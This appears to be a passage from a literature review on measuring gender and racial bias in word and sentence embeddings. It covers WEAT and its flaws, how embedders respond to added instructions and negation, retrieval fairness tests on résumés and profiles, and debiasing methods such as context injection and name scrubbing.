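*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that the choice of group words can reverse a WEAT result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the group words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was at its maximum both times. When each set contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values. "Dog" and "cat" got an effect size of 2 from a raw difference of only 0.001.

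These examples are extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the associations as highly significant because the p-value was 0, but two single words can be split in only two ways. Since the test counts only splits that exceed the original, the p-value had to be 0 or 0.5. Results from 20 group words and dozens of tested words are much harder to manipulate, though they still depend on which words are chosen. Uriot's words for wealth include "ample" four times and "opulent" three times, along with "fat" and "fertile", and the words for poverty include "lean" and "tight". Part of the measured association between ethnic groups and wealth may therefore not be about wealth.

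Ethayarajh and colleagues identified a second flaw, which involves word frequency. In the older word vectors they studied, a vector's length depends on how often the word appears. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a neutral word can seem biased if one group word is more common than the other. They add that pairs like "man" and "woman" appear about equally often, so the problem is more serious for more loosely matched lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Their proof covers word2vec-type and GloVe vectors and doesn't carry over directly to models that embed whole texts.

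Their alternative, the relational inner product association (RIPA), takes the inner product of a word's vector and the main direction of the differences between paired words, without first scaling the word's vector to length 1. Uriot's projection measure uses nearly the same calculation. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider RIPA robust to the choice of pairs, but *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) warns that the choice can change the scores significantly.

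Schröder and colleagues found a related problem in BERT. The directions from 25 gender pairs had little in common, and the first component mostly reflected two unusual pairs. Without those two, the component represented the others better. Uriot's AUC check helps guard against this problem, because a direction based on a few unusual pairs is unlikely to separate all the group words, but it can't show that the direction contains only gender.

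### Detecting bias and measuring its size

Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a bias score. It should indicate no bias only when every tested word is equally close to both groups, and its possible range should be the same in every model. The association difference of a single word meets only the first requirement, and the WEAT effect size meets only the second. For example, if "nurse" and "engineer" both had an association difference of 0.10, and "receptionist" and "mechanic" both had −0.04, the effect size would be zero even though each word is closer to one group than to the other.

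This matters less for a study of stereotypes, which concerns the gap between the two types of job, than for a user who wants every text to be neutral. A more serious problem for debiasing is that the effect size is undefined when all the association differences are equal, because it is divided by their standard deviation, which is then zero. A perfect debiasing context would make them all equal, and a nearly perfect one would leave tiny random differences that the division could turn into a large effect size in either direction.

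The effect size can also rank two cases in the wrong order. Schröder and colleagues compared two selections of job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The selection in which male-typed and female-typed jobs were more clearly separated had the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming a bias but not for measuring how large it is, and that researchers should always report its p-value. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect size may be an artefact of how a model's vectors are distributed.

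Other researchers have tried to fix the scores. *The SAME score* (2022) keeps cosine similarity and some principles of WEAT but reformulates the parts that cause problems. Even with a better formula, tests would still need a placebo, because the compression happens in the vectors themselves. For a test of context injection in one model, reporting the raw gap, the effect size and both counts would at least reveal the patterns in the table.

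### Bias scores and bias in applications

A low bias score is useful mainly if it predicts fairer results. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with two types of word vector, word2vec and fastText. They made the vectors more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training texts or by adjusting the finished vectors. With each version, they measured WEAT and trained systems for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. They measured application bias as the difference between groups in precision (the share of the system's detections that were correct) or recall (the share of true cases it found).

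No relationship between WEAT and application bias held across all conditions. The clearest was in the pronoun task, where the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText. The researchers had expected the link to be strongest in this task because it shares common career words with the WEAT lists. For English hate speech, the correlation based on recall was moderately positive when they adjusted finished vectors and moderately negative when they rebalanced the training texts. They advise developers to measure bias in the application itself.

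*The SAME score* replies that embeddings serve many applications, so scores computed directly on the vectors remain useful alongside tests of specific tasks. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained a further system on the vectors, which could learn from any part of them, whereas search engines often use cosine similarity directly. This is why Uriot considers WEAT closer to real use than the projection measure, and it makes the finding less damaging for retrieval. But real queries and documents are rarely single words like "she", so a smaller gap on a word list still has to be checked against actual rankings.

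### From words to sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into several bland templates, such as "This is [word]", and compares the sentence vectors. The paper applied SEAT to seven models, including BERT and an early version of GPT.

Some results were hard to reconcile. A model that associates men with mathematics and women with the arts should give a similar result when science replaces mathematics. But the p-values for the two tests were 0.00001 and 0.14 in BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 in GPT. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may be less neutral than they seem, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. Either way, they caution that a result may not extend beyond the specific words and sentences in the test.

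The surrounding sentence also affected the scores. One test examined whether models associate competence less with women's names than with men's. In BERT, the effect size was 0.39 with the bland templates and 1.17 with sentences about an engineer, though neither version mentioned bias or told the model to ignore gender. If ordinary wording can make this much difference, a change in score after adding a debiasing context could come from the context's length, vocabulary or grammar as well as its meaning. Uriot's formulas also compare texts of several sentences with single group words, a mismatch that May and colleagues avoided by putting both sides of the comparison into sentences.

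May and colleagues also note that SEAT, like WEAT, can detect a bias but can't show that there is none. Uriot uses p-values partly to decide whether debiasing has worked. But a gap can lose significance because one occupation crossed the midpoint, because the test has too few words, or because the context made the measurements noisier. A p-value that rises above 0.05 after the context is added doesn't show that the stereotype has disappeared or even weakened.

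## Experiments on contextual cues and instructions

Context injection can work only if a statement about a person outweighs the usual associations of that person's job in the model's embeddings. Uriot found that models incorporated affirmative contexts much more readily than the debiasing context. Other experiments, most of them more recent and designed for other purposes, have separately tested how models handle explicit statements of gender, task instructions, and words such as "not" and "without".

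### A stated gender and a stereotyped job

The simplest case is a sentence that states the person's gender outright. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books containing about 26 million words. They collected the model's vectors for words such as "mother" and "uncle" in real sentences and fitted a linear classifier to separate the female words from the male ones. The classifier was about 92% accurate and gave them a gender direction.

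They then built 5,148 sentences on the pattern "The woman is a plumber", took the vector of the job title, and recorded which side of the gender direction it fell on. A job counted as female-typed if women held more than half of those jobs according to Dutch labour statistics. The side matched the stated gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and in 43.7% of those that went against it.

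Many Dutch job titles have two forms. The unmarked form was historically male and now applies to anyone, while the other has a suffix that makes it explicitly female, as in "verpleger" and "verpleegster" for a nurse. When a sentence paired a woman with an unmarked, male-typed title, the vector matched her gender in 9% of cases, compared with 83% when the title had the female suffix. Regrouping the published results by job title shows that the subject of the sentence contributed little.

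| Share of job titles on the female side | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked title, male-typed job | 7% | 9% |
| Unmarked title, female-typed job | 60% | 60% |
| Title with female suffix, male-typed job | – | 83% |
| Title with female suffix, female-typed job | – | 97% |

Unmarked titles fell on the female side about equally often whether the sentence was about a man or a woman. Only the suffix, which is part of the title itself, made a large difference.

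These shares count only which side of the midpoint each title falls on, so they would not reflect a title's move towards the female side unless it crossed the midpoint. The midpoint may also be off, because the test's formula leaves out the constant that the classifier uses to place its boundary. Comparing the same title's position in sentences about men and in sentences about women would avoid both problems.

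Results from one small Dutch model can show that a plain statement of gender doesn't always affect the job title's vector, even though attention allows it to, but they aren't enough to estimate how often this happens in current English embedders. The model was trained on little text, and only to predict hidden words, not to compare texts. The unmarked Dutch title is also the male title, so it leans male in a way that English "nurse" doesn't. Klein and colleagues add that their gender direction mixes grammatical form with stereotype, so they can't attribute the effect of the suffix to grammar alone.

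### Relevant, irrelevant and random instructions

An instruction requires more of a model than a stated fact does, because the model has to treat the rest of the text differently. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested whether instructions improve a text's vector only when they suit the task. They wrote five instructions for each of four tasks, such as detecting toxic comments or identifying a topic, and added five strings of random words as a control. Using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they embedded the same texts with each instruction, with each random string, and with nothing added. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of vectors and used its performance to measure how much usable information about the task the vectors contained.

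They found no consistent link between an instruction's relevance and its benefit. On toxic comments and film reviews, adding any text, even random words, generally improved BERT's vectors and worsened GPT-2's. Relevant instructions clearly outperformed random words only in BERT, and even there not for topics. The random words served as a placebo context, which Uriot's experiment lacked. Without them, the gains in BERT could have been mistaken for an effect of the instructions' meaning.

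In a further test, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy embedded the instruction separately and averaged its vector with the vector of each text. Classifier scores for one set of BERT vectors stayed between 60.47 and 60.49, whatever the instruction. Averaging every text vector with the same instruction vector only moves the text vectors closer together and shifts them all by the same amount, and a classifier can adjust to both changes. A useful effect therefore has to come from attention between the instruction and the text.

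The three models date from 2018 and 2019, and none was trained to follow instructions. Dimension counts by Tsukagoshi and Sasano showed that newer models do respond to instructions, although the changes were much smaller in Nomic's embedder, which accepts only fixed labels. Such counts can't show whether the vectors change as the instruction requires.

Luo and Chatziafratis report a more direct test. A customer's message is compared with one that expresses the same feeling and one that makes the same request, and the instruction specifies which of the two should be closer. A model that ignores the instruction scores 100, and one that always follows it scores 200. Models trained without instructions matched the instruction in about half of the cases, no better than a model that ignores it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which was trained with instructions, scored 190.

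Missing information did not cause the first group's failure. A vector can contain a fact that has little effect on similarity, as a related test on news articles showed. A classifier could identify the country from every model's vectors with at least 94% accuracy, yet the articles did not group by country. Luo and Chatziafratis then reweighted the embedder's tokens using the attention weights of a language model that had read the question. The classifier's accuracy barely changed, but the grouping by country improved by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale.

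### Measuring how an instruction moves a query

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tracked these movements in eight current embedders with 0.3 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks included matching school science questions with their answers and matching English sentences with translations into eight languages. The roughly 50 instructions included suitable ones such as "Retrieve the answer to the question", instructions for unrelated tasks, and random keystrokes.

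They used three measures. Let *Q* be the vector of the query alone, *P* the vector of the query with the instruction, and *A* the vector of the correct text. For a single query,

$$\text{displacement}=1-\cos(P,Q)$$

$$\text{similarity improvement}=\cos(P,A)-\cos(Q,A)$$

$$\text{angulation}=\cos(P-Q,\;A-Q)$$

An instruction's score is the average over all queries. Displacement measures how far the query moves, similarity improvement measures how much closer it gets to the correct text, and angulation measures how directly it moves towards that text. In the following invented example, the query and the answer are 60 degrees apart, and the instruction turns the query by 20 degrees.

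| Direction of the turn | Displacement | Similarity improvement | Angulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the answer | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Sideways | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Away from the answer | 0.06 | −0.33 | −0.77 |

Displacement can't distinguish the three cases, but it is the only one of the three measures that applies directly to a debiasing context. The other two need a correct text as a target, and no single text is the correct match for a nurse of unknown gender.

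Seven of the instructions tested on the science questions were about retrieval, but only one to four of these were among each model's seven best-scoring instructions. A string of random keystrokes was among the best for Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models on this task. On average, the retrieval instructions scored significantly higher than the rest in seven of the eight models. However, whether an instruction was about retrieval explained no more than about 10% of the variation in scores in seven models, and 27% in the other.

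How far the instructions moved the queries may explain why keystrokes could do so well. In seven models, instructions that moved the queries less tended to score higher, with rank correlations between −0.59 and −0.85. The unaltered question was already a good query, so instructions that barely moved it did little harm. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, most of the retrieval instructions made questions less similar to their answers. More encouragingly, most models moved queries in a recognizably different way when the instruction was about translating.

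### Paraphrases as distractors

Ordinary benchmarks rarely show whether a model has followed an instruction. If every text in the collection is an answer, the model can succeed by finding the text closest in subject to the query. Myntti and colleagues therefore added a paraphrase of each query to the collection, which is very similar to the query but doesn't answer it. The table gives recall at rank 1 (the share of queries for which the correct text came first) on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

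| | Paragraphs only | With unrelated questions | With paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.014 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.470 |

Adding unrelated questions hurt retrieval only slightly, so neither the larger collection nor the presence of questions explains the sharp drop in performance. The correct paragraph was still among the top five for 78% of queries. In most cases, the paraphrase ranked first.

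Myntti and colleagues trace the failure to contrastive training, which normally pushes a query away only from wrong documents, so it doesn't penalize placing a question next to its own paraphrase. The fine-tuning added this penalty in half of its examples. It also taught the model to retrieve the paraphrase when a different instruction asked for equivalent questions. The two tasks used the same questions, so only the instruction indicated which text was correct.

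Several details suggest that the problem comes from training rather than a fixed limit of embeddings. The improvement required no change to the model's design or vector length, and most of it came within the first third of a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning on the same material without paraphrases as wrong answers brought no improvement. Two models also did well on translation without this fine-tuning. With paraphrases in the collection, the best recall of multilingual-e5-large-instruct and Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-0.6b fell only from about 0.99 to about 0.95, while that of the other six models dropped to between 0.25 and 0.67.

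However, the fine-tuned model still lost about a third of its correct first-place rankings when the paraphrases were present. When Myntti and colleagues tested it on the science questions, recall with paraphrases rose only from 0.000 to 0.003. That task was hard even without paraphrases (0.051), which left little room for improvement, but the result doesn't show that the skill transfers. The training also didn't include any instruction to disregard an attribute.

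The same Qwen3 model scored 190 out of 200 in one test of following instructions and 0.014 out of 1 in another. In the first test, which used customer messages, each candidate matched the query in one respect, and the instruction had to determine which match counted more. In the second, a paraphrase matched the query in almost every respect, so the instruction had to outweigh a very large difference in similarity. Context injection is more like the first test, because gender stereotypes in embeddings are usually small differences between two similar values. Small differences are easier to reduce but also easier to overcorrect.

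### Negation and exclusion

"Gender is unknown" and "ignore gender" both mention gender, even though it should not affect the result. Searches with "not" or "without" have the same problem, and researchers have studied them more thoroughly.

NevIR is the paired search test on which all-mpnet-base-v2 did worse than guessing. The two documents in each pair differ only in a negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original finding that most search models do no better than guessing. Newer embedders such as GritLM did better than older ones. Language models that read the query and the candidate documents together did best, but still did worse than people.

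van den Elsen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, whose queries exclude something, as in a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. They then did the reverse. Skill at one task carried over to the other only in a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together and outputs a score. Embedders, which have to compress each text into a vector in advance, improved mainly on the kind of data they had trained on. This is a warning for anyone who hopes that training on negation would also teach a model to handle "unknown".

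More recent commercial models have the same weakness. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, ran 3,452 ExcluIR queries through two embedders from OpenAI and two from the Qwen3 series. The right document was among the top five for about 94% of queries, but so was the excluded one for 73% to 89%. Their remedy works outside the embedding. A language model extracts the excluded topic from the query, and the search system subtracts a fraction of each document's similarity to that topic from its score:

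$$\text{new score}=\cos(d,q)-\beta\,\cos(d,q_{\text{excluded}})$$

Here *d* is the document, *q* is the full query, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues rescale the similarities to a common range before combining them. In OpenAI's larger model, setting β to 0.3 reduced the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five from 89% to 54%, and recall of the right document hardly changed. With β at 1, excluded documents almost disappeared, but average recall across the four models fell to between 78% and 84%. The method doesn't transfer directly to gender bias, which is a difference between two similarities, because subtracting a document's similarity to "gender" could leave that difference intact.

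Some of the evidence exaggerates the problem, because people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In a typical example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) used a test set that follows this pattern. In 13 of 18 tests, models rated every reversed instruction as closer to the original than every faithful rewording.

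Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. The two best of nine model set-ups now scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons, while others stayed near chance. These percentages are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each type. Tests of context injection should use a similar control, with the debiasing context and the placebo context differing from the baseline text by the same number of words.

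A vector can encode a negation without much effect on similarity. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, adding "not" to a caption shifted its vector in a direction pointing slightly away from images of the negated concept. Ranking images by this shift alone was correct about 70% of the time, but the shift was too weak to reverse the ranking based on the whole caption. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that match text to audio. Their vectors encoded which sounds a query mentioned better than which ones it excluded. Queries that excluded a sound acted like weaker requests for it, and the models still ranked recordings that contained it higher.

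Researchers disagree about whether training can teach single-vector embedding models to reject what a query excludes. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), which also studies models for images and text, argues that a single vector can't both match what a query wants and reject what it doesn't want. Rejection requires a negative weight on the unwanted concept, and the paper presents a proof that contrastive training never pushes the model towards one. Cross-encoders' better results on both negation benchmarks fit this view. But Myntti and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach single-vector models to avoid a close but wrong match, and Truong and colleagues improved an embedder's handling of negation by training it on suitable examples. The limitation may therefore come more from ordinary training data than from what a single vector can express.

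Debiasing also requires less than exclusion does. A query for flowers other than tulips needs a negative component in the direction of tulips to rank documents about tulips lower. The embedding of a text about a nurse of unknown gender only needs a component of zero along the gender direction, so a model could produce it even if it failed every exclusion test.

Few benchmarks test such neutrality directly. The closest, by Truong and colleagues, rewrites statements in three ways and checks the order of their similarity to the original. A cautious version should be the most similar, followed by a version saying there is no evidence, and then a denial. In the earlier global warming example, all-mpnet-base-v2 broke this order by placing the denial closer to the original than the statement about missing evidence.

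### Comparison with Uriot's findings

Much of this evidence fits Uriot's contrast between affirmative and debiasing contexts. It also supports the explanation suggested earlier, that a vector reflects a mention of gender more reliably than a statement that the gender is unknown.

The contrast may therefore partly reflect vocabulary, since only the affirmative contexts contain a word for one of the groups. Uriot introduced the method with a neutral sentence that names both groups, "It could be a man or a woman", but used "gender is unknown" in the experiment. Comparing the two sentences would help show whether models handle neutral meaning poorly in general or only when it is worded this way.

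Klein and colleagues found that even an affirmative statement left the job title's vector largely where it was, which seems to conflict with Uriot's results. But both results could hold in the same model, because Klein and colleagues examined only the title's vector, while Uriot examined the vector of the whole text, to which the word "woman" contributes directly. In that case, the affirmative context would mainly cause a common shift, which Uriot's count of texts on the female side can't distinguish from a real change in how the model represents the job.

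The two studies also differ on which gender is harder to convey. In the Dutch model, unmarked titles tended to fall on the male side, while several of Uriot's models failed to register "This person is a man". A fixed midpoint could explain both results. If a model places most texts on one side of it, statements that point to the other side will seem to have little effect.

The findings also conflict on whether better models respond better to context. Uriot concluded that models do if they rank higher on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the usual ranking of embedding models by task performance. In the experiments by Myntti and colleagues, high scores on the science questions mostly went with instructions that barely moved the query. The two models that withstood paraphrases in translation have about 0.6 billion parameters each, while Octen-Embedding-8B, with 7.6 billion, fell to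 0.67. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other, but a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will respond to an added sentence as intended.

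## Experiments on search and retrieval

A stereotype in the embeddings affects search engine users only if it changes which texts appear near the top of the results. Scores from word lists predict such effects poorly, so researchers also test searches directly. Most change the gender or name in a text and record whether its rank changes. Uriot also added a debiasing context to a query, but only in a very small test.

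### A search for army officers

Uriot wrote 20 short passages. Fifteen describe senior officers, in five sets of three that differ only in gender. For example, one set has "She commanded the largest naval fleet in the history of the nation" and the same sentence with "She" replaced by "He" and by "This person". The other five are about unrelated subjects, such as a cat on a windowsill. The plain query is "I want to find information about a high-ranking personnel in the army". The other three add "This person is a female", "This person is a male" or "This person's gender is not known".

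The embedder was UAE-Large-V1, one of only three models that seemed to take the debiasing context into account when Uriot compared the template texts with group words. Even so, the debiasing query was closest to the female passages, followed by the neutral and then the male ones. For the other queries, each cell of the table gives the ranks of the neutral, male and female versions, in that order.

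| Subject of the passage | Plain query | Female query | Male query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual on warfare | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 1 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Promotion to brigadier general | 4, 6, 8 | 6, 10, 2 | 4, 5, 9 |
| Counterinsurgency strategy | 5, 7, 9 | 8, 11, 3 | 3, 6, 10 |
| Naval fleet | 10, 13, 14 | 13, 15, 9 | 8, 12, 14 |
| Aircraft carrier | 11, 12, 15 | 12, 14, 7 | 11, 13, 15 |

For the plain query, the neutral version came first and the female version last in every set. Uriot points out that a top-10 search would miss five relevant passages, but gender explains little of this loss, because two of the missing passages are female, two are male and one is neutral. All five are about ships, while the query is about the army. All 15 relevant passages ranked above the unrelated ones for the plain query, so a top-15 search would have found them all.

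### Combining a female and a male query

Uriot proposes an algorithm that chooses the length of the list automatically:

1. Add "This person is a female" to the query and retrieve the *k* most similar passages.
2. Add "This person is a male" instead, and rank the whole collection again.
3. Find the passage from the first list that ranks lowest in the second ranking.
4. Return the second ranking down to and including that passage.

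With *k* set to 10, the female passage about the aircraft carrier is seventh in the first list. It ranks 15th for the male query, so the algorithm returns 15 passages, which are exactly the relevant ones.

The algorithm uses affirmative contexts because models reflect them much more reliably than they reflect a statement that the gender is unknown. The female query moved the female version to the top of every set. The male query had less effect, and the neutral version still ranked above the male one each time. The method also depends on a relevant passage about the other gender ranking above an unrelated one, as it did here.

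In the published rankings, the result depends on the settings. Any *k* from 7 to 15 returns the 15 relevant passages, but a *k* of 6 returns only 10, and a *k* of 16 adds two unrelated ones. Starting with the male query and a *k* of 10 returns 13 passages and misses two of the male ones. The final list also follows the male ranking, so the order is no more neutral, and a chatbot that read only the first five passages would see none of the female ones.

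A test with one model and 20 hand-written passages can't show how well the method works in practice. The unrelated passages were so different that many cut-offs would have excluded them. A real collection contains many partly relevant texts, and a single low-ranked match could bring in a large number of them. Uriot describes the algorithm as an initial concept that needs further study.

### Averaging gender-swapped texts

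An older method averages the word vectors from a sentence and from a copy with the genders swapped. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested it in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The system used ELMo, an early model that computes word vectors in context, and they applied the averaging to each test sentence.

They measured bias as the difference in F1, an accuracy score out of 100, between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The gap fell from 29.6 to 11.1 points on hard sentences and from 7.1 to 1.1 on sentences with grammatical clues. Much of the improvement came from neutralizing the system's other set of word vectors, GloVe, which by itself reduced the gap on hard sentences to 14.3. Retraining the system on gender-swapped data worked better, leaving a gap of 1.0.

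Uriot considers this method impractical because someone has to find and replace every gendered word. A more basic problem is that swapping changes only words that state a gender. "This person is a nurse" contains no such words, so swapping leaves it unchanged and the stereotype remains.

A user could get around this by adding the two affirmative contexts to the query and averaging the results. If *q*_f and *q*_m are the vectors of the female and male queries and *d* is a document's vector, all scaled to length 1, then

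$$\frac{q_f+q_m}{2}\cdot d=\frac{q_f\cdot d+q_m\cdot d}{2}$$

The averaged query therefore ranks documents by their mean similarity to the two gendered queries. This takes only one search and treats the two queries equally, unlike Uriot's algorithm. But if "nurse" makes both queries lean female, the average will lean female too. Uriot did not test this variant.

### Names on résumés

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran a much larger test on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different names at the top of each résumé, using 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They then used three embedders based on the language model Mistral-7B to compare the résumés with each job description, selected the top 10%, and tested whether some groups appeared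 more often than others. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison between groups had 27 tests.

White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's names in all 27 tests that compared the two groups. These percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. The same names recur on every résumé, so a few unusually favoured names could strongly affect the results.

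The gender differences did not follow occupational stereotypes. One of the three occupations in which a model favoured female names was an engineering category where only 15% of US workers are women. A context that weakened the link between jobs and gender might therefore leave a general advantage for male names in place.

Two further experiments show how details unrelated to gender or race can affect the results. When résumés were cut down to a name and job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured female names. A name makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one, and so does an added sentence.

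The other experiment changed how common the names were. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan substituted White names about as common as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The main result for race therefore depended heavily on word frequency, which can also differ between a debiasing context and a placebo context.

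### Gendered wording in freelancer profiles

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, indicated gender through grammar and left names out. They used language models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages, based on patterns from a real hiring platform, and to make copies of 669 of them with the gender changed. In French, for example, "consultant expérimenté" became "consultante expérimentée". They then used 11 embedding models to rank both versions of these profiles against the same competitors for 200 short queries and 200 longer project briefs.

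In English and Dutch, the two versions differed by less than one place on average. This is partly because the text changed so little, since an English profile may contain few gendered pronouns or none. The result is therefore compatible with the name effects that Wilson and Caliskan found in English.

In French, Spanish and German, the average difference was between 80 and 525 places. Most of these shifts occurred far below the profiles a recruiter would look at, but the top ten changed too. With E5-base and French briefs, when at least one version made the top ten, both did in only 20% of cases.

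The table gives results for French. The direction score runs from −1, when every shift favours the masculine version, to 1, when every shift favours the feminine version.

| Model | Average shift, short queries | Average shift, briefs | Direction, short queries | Direction, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (large) | 252 | 431 | −0.56 | −0.96 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 277 | 198 | −0.63 | −0.82 |
| PPLX Embed | 267 | 122 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
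| Qwen3-Embedding | 116 | 106 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 179 | 114 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

In all eight models outside the E5 family, the average shift was smaller for briefs than for short queries in French, Spanish and German. In the three E5 models, it was larger for briefs in all three languages. Smaller shifts weren't always more balanced. In Nomic's model, for example, they favoured the masculine version more consistently.

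A longer query can make rankings steadier even if the added text isn't about gender. A debiasing context might have the same effect just because it adds words. This comparison is only suggestive, because the briefs were separate searches rather than longer versions of the short queries.

Shifts of hundreds of places would also be a problem for Uriot's algorithm. If just one profile from the first list ranked 300th for the second query, the algorithm would return 300 profiles. Choosing a different model may be simpler. Arctic Embed v2 (large) gave the best search results for briefs and had little directional bias in any of the three languages, although its average shifts still exceeded 100 places.

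### How gender and word matching overlap

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examined how such differences arise inside five small search models. It used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document in male, female and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the title of the relevant document recommends nursing as a career for men, for women or for "you". Many documents scored about the same in all versions. Where scores differed, the gendered versions usually scored lower than the neutral one, and female versions tended to score lower than male ones.

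To locate the cause, the researchers ran a model on two versions of a document. They copied internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how much the score changed. The difference was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the gendered words before the first layer. A few attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) near the end of the model then carried much of it into the text's final vector. In MiniLM, one of the five models, the effect was spread across more heads.

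Replacing these heads' output with its average generally reduced the differences between versions, which confirmed their role. But some of the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions remained where the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" Replacing "partner" with a gendered word introduces a gender and removes a match with the query. The heads paid more attention to matching words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry information about both gender and matching words.

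Because of this overlap, adding words to a query can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to their intended meaning. For instance, the word "gender" might bring up documents that discuss gender. In the army search, the debiasing context and every neutral passage contain "person". Word matching should therefore have favoured the neutral passages. The female passages still ranked first, so the shared word can't explain the over-compensation.

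Removing words causes a similar problem. Changing "mother" to "parent" makes a text more neutral, but it also changes which queries the text matches. A fair test needs to control for this, so if the debiasing context shares a word with some of the documents, the placebo context should contain that word too.

Chen and colleagues also tried to control gender inside the model by adding a vector that represented the average difference between male and female versions. When they added it to the vectors of gendered words, the gap between male and female documents shrank whether the vector pointed in the male or the female direction. They suggest that this may have been only noise. Adding the vector at the late attention heads did favour one gender or the other, depending on its direction, but it could also affect word matching.

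In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) instead built a ranking model that represents each word by several vectors, which capture different aspects of its meaning. They halved the weight of the two aspects most sensitive to gender. On 1,765 queries without gendered words, a measure of the imbalance between male and female words in the top ten passages fell from 0.064 to 0.053. Ranking quality on a standard test dropped slightly, from 0.334 to 0.325. The method requires a model that represents words in this way.

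### Removing names and gendered words

Users of any embedding service can delete words from a text before they send it. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) tested deleting names with 19 models. In the first story of one example, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. The second story describes the same events but calls the character Jelani, and in the third, Alejandro eats the bird. All but one of the models rated the first story as more similar to the third than to the second, apparently because of the shared name.

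The researchers had language models delete names from texts before embedding them. They first tested this on 50 sets of three paragraphs: an original, a paraphrase with different names, and an unrelated paragraph with the same names as the original. They used AUC to measure how well similarity to the original separated the paraphrases from the unrelated paragraphs. Deleting the names raised the AUC for all-mpnet-base-v2 from 0.23, which is worse than guessing, to 0.93.

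They had designed these examples to expose the problem, and the gains on standard data were smaller. On 608 sentence pairs from a paraphrase test, the same model's score rose from 0.79 to 0.80, and every model improved at least slightly. On a test of machine-written summaries, rank correlation with human ratings rose for 17 models and fell for two.

Deleting names can also remove information that the user needs, for instance in an article about Albert Einstein. The deletion instructions were to keep words such as "he" and "she", so the texts could still reveal gender. The tests measured whether names distort judgments of meaning, but they did not measure whether models treat groups differently.

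Scrubbing is a broader method that also removes pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested it with nine embedding models on short biographies from 24,000 synthetic résumés. They trained classifiers to predict gender from each biography's vector and other information in the résumé. Accuracy was 97% to 99.5% with the original biographies and 75% to 80% with the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

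They also trained models to score applicants, deliberately using past scores that were biased against women. With OpenAI's larger embedder and the original biographies, women made up 25 of the 100 highest-scoring applicants. With scrubbed biographies, the split between the genders was 46 to 54. Scrubbing made selection more balanced with all nine embedders. Training the scoring model to suppress gender information also helped with the original biographies, but less than scrubbing did. Combining the two gave mixed results.

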